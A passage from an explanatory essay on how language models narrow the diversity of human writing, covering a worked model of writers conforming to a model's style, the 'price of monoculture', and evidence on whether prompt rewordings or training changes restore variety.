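where *P* is the average of the writers' new styles and *β* is how much of its old style the model keeps.

Suppose Ann prefers "however" for 10% of her contrasts and Ben for 50%, while the model uses it for 90%. Let *α* and *β* be 0.5 and *λ* be 0.8. Ann's first target is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 90, or 74%, and she moves halfway there, to 42%. Ben's target is 82%, so he moves to 66%. Their average is then 54%, and a retrained model moves halfway towards it, from 90% to 72%. This lowers Ann's target at the second step to 59.6%, and she reaches 51%.

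A third arrangement gives each writer a personal model that learns partly from that writer's text. In the table's last column, 75% of the feedback comes from the model's user and 25% from the average of both writers.

| Use of "however" (Ann / Ben) | Fixed model | Retrained shared model | Personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% / 50% | 10% / 50% | 10% / 50% |
| Step 1 | 42% / 66% | 42% / 66% | 42% / 66% |
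| Step 2 | 58% / 74% | 51% / 67% | 49% / 69% |
| Step 3 | 66% / 78% | 53% / 65% | 49% / 68% |
| Long run | 74% / 82% | 26% / 34% | 20% / 40% |

With a shared model, the gap between Ann and Ben shrinks from 40 points to 8, whether or not the developer retrains it. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all writers conform equally, because the final gap is 1 − *λ* times the original one. Retraining only changes where the writers end up. A fixed model pulls them towards its own habits, while a retrained one eventually returns to the average of their original preferences. Personal models preserve more of the difference, here 20 points.

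The researchers simulated 100 writers with invented styles. A measure of diversity ended at 0.057 when personal models learned only from the average and at 0.171 when each learned only from its own user. One drawback of personal models, which the equations leave out, is that a model that copies its user's style might also start to copy their opinions. OpenAI's rule about objectivity is meant to prevent this.

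Writers return to the human average only if the model learns that average accurately. Typicality bias and similar pressures in training would make the model favor common choices more than people do. If retraining squared the shares and rescaled them to total 100%, a model trained on writers who use "however" 30% of the time would use it only about 16% of the time, and would pull those writers below their original average. The equations also leave out writers who drop "delve" because models use it.

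Thejaswi and colleagues then ask how much writers would choose to conform. In their account, a writer gains from being easy to read (*b*), loses by departing from their preferred style (*c*), and gains from being different from other writers (*θ*). With the same values for everyone, and *b* greater than *θ*, each writer's best choice is

*λ* = (*b* − *θ*)/(*b* − *θ* + *c*).

If *b* is 2 and the other two are 1, everyone sets conformity at 0.5. But any difference between two writers benefits both of them, and each writer considers only their own benefit. The best choice for the group is found by replacing *θ* with 2*θ*, which lowers conformity to zero in this example. Writers would then be twice as far from the model's norm, and diversity would be four times as great because the researchers measure it by squared distances. They call this ratio the price of monoculture.

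The ratio is 1, with no loss, when *θ* is zero and nobody gains from being different. Aircraft manuals are probably close to that case and poems are far from it. The mathematics shows that individually sensible choices could leave everyone with too little variety, but we don't know how often they do because nobody has measured *b*, *c* or *θ* for real writers.

### Better prompts

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the hivemind study that developers would need to change how they train models, because answers stayed alike even with min-p, a word-sampling method designed to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human raters in the min-p inventors' own study found no gain in diversity. Min-p's failure is therefore weak evidence against other methods that don't require retraining.

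Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, with 15 models and 12 topics. In one rewording, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

All five made the embeddings of the answers more varied. With the poet prompt, the estimated number of independent directions in which they varied rose from about 14 to 45. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that a labelling model could classify also fell, from 48% to about 35%.

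The evidence for new ideas is much weaker. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might be more inventive or they might be confused, but nobody rated their quality.

Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 assistants with their base model and concluded that prompting can't undo the loss of diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues compared one prompt with another and had no base model. Both findings can be right if prompting makes a finished assistant more varied than it is by default but still less varied than its base model, which is the pattern in the Tülu 3 poems.

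A company can add such an instruction to every creative request, so users wouldn't have to learn these tricks. But someone who wants a simple rhyme for a birthday card might then get something startling.

### Changes to training

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the hivemind study never tested a change to training. Other researchers have, and the method that preserves the most variety also has the greatest drawbacks. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but also many of its weaknesses in mathematics and storytelling.

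Fine-tuning on a wider range of answers, as in Olmo's Instruct line and Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiment, has smaller drawbacks. It could still make a model's fiction worse, because some people write dull stories and a model that matched human variety exactly would write them too.

Developers could lessen that drawback by discarding weak examples, then favouring the rarer ones that remain. In preference training, they could similarly correct raters' scores for typicality. Either method could still fail if the people who pick out the weak examples share the raters' taste for the familiar, because they would discard strange stories along with bad ones.

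A fair comparison between prompts and training would count variety only among answers that people think are good. Readers could be given 100 stories from each version of a model, without being told which version wrote them, then set aside any they wouldn't finish and count the different plots among the rest. If a prompt produced 40 different plots but readers would finish only 10 of them, it would have achieved less than a training method that produced 20 they would finish.
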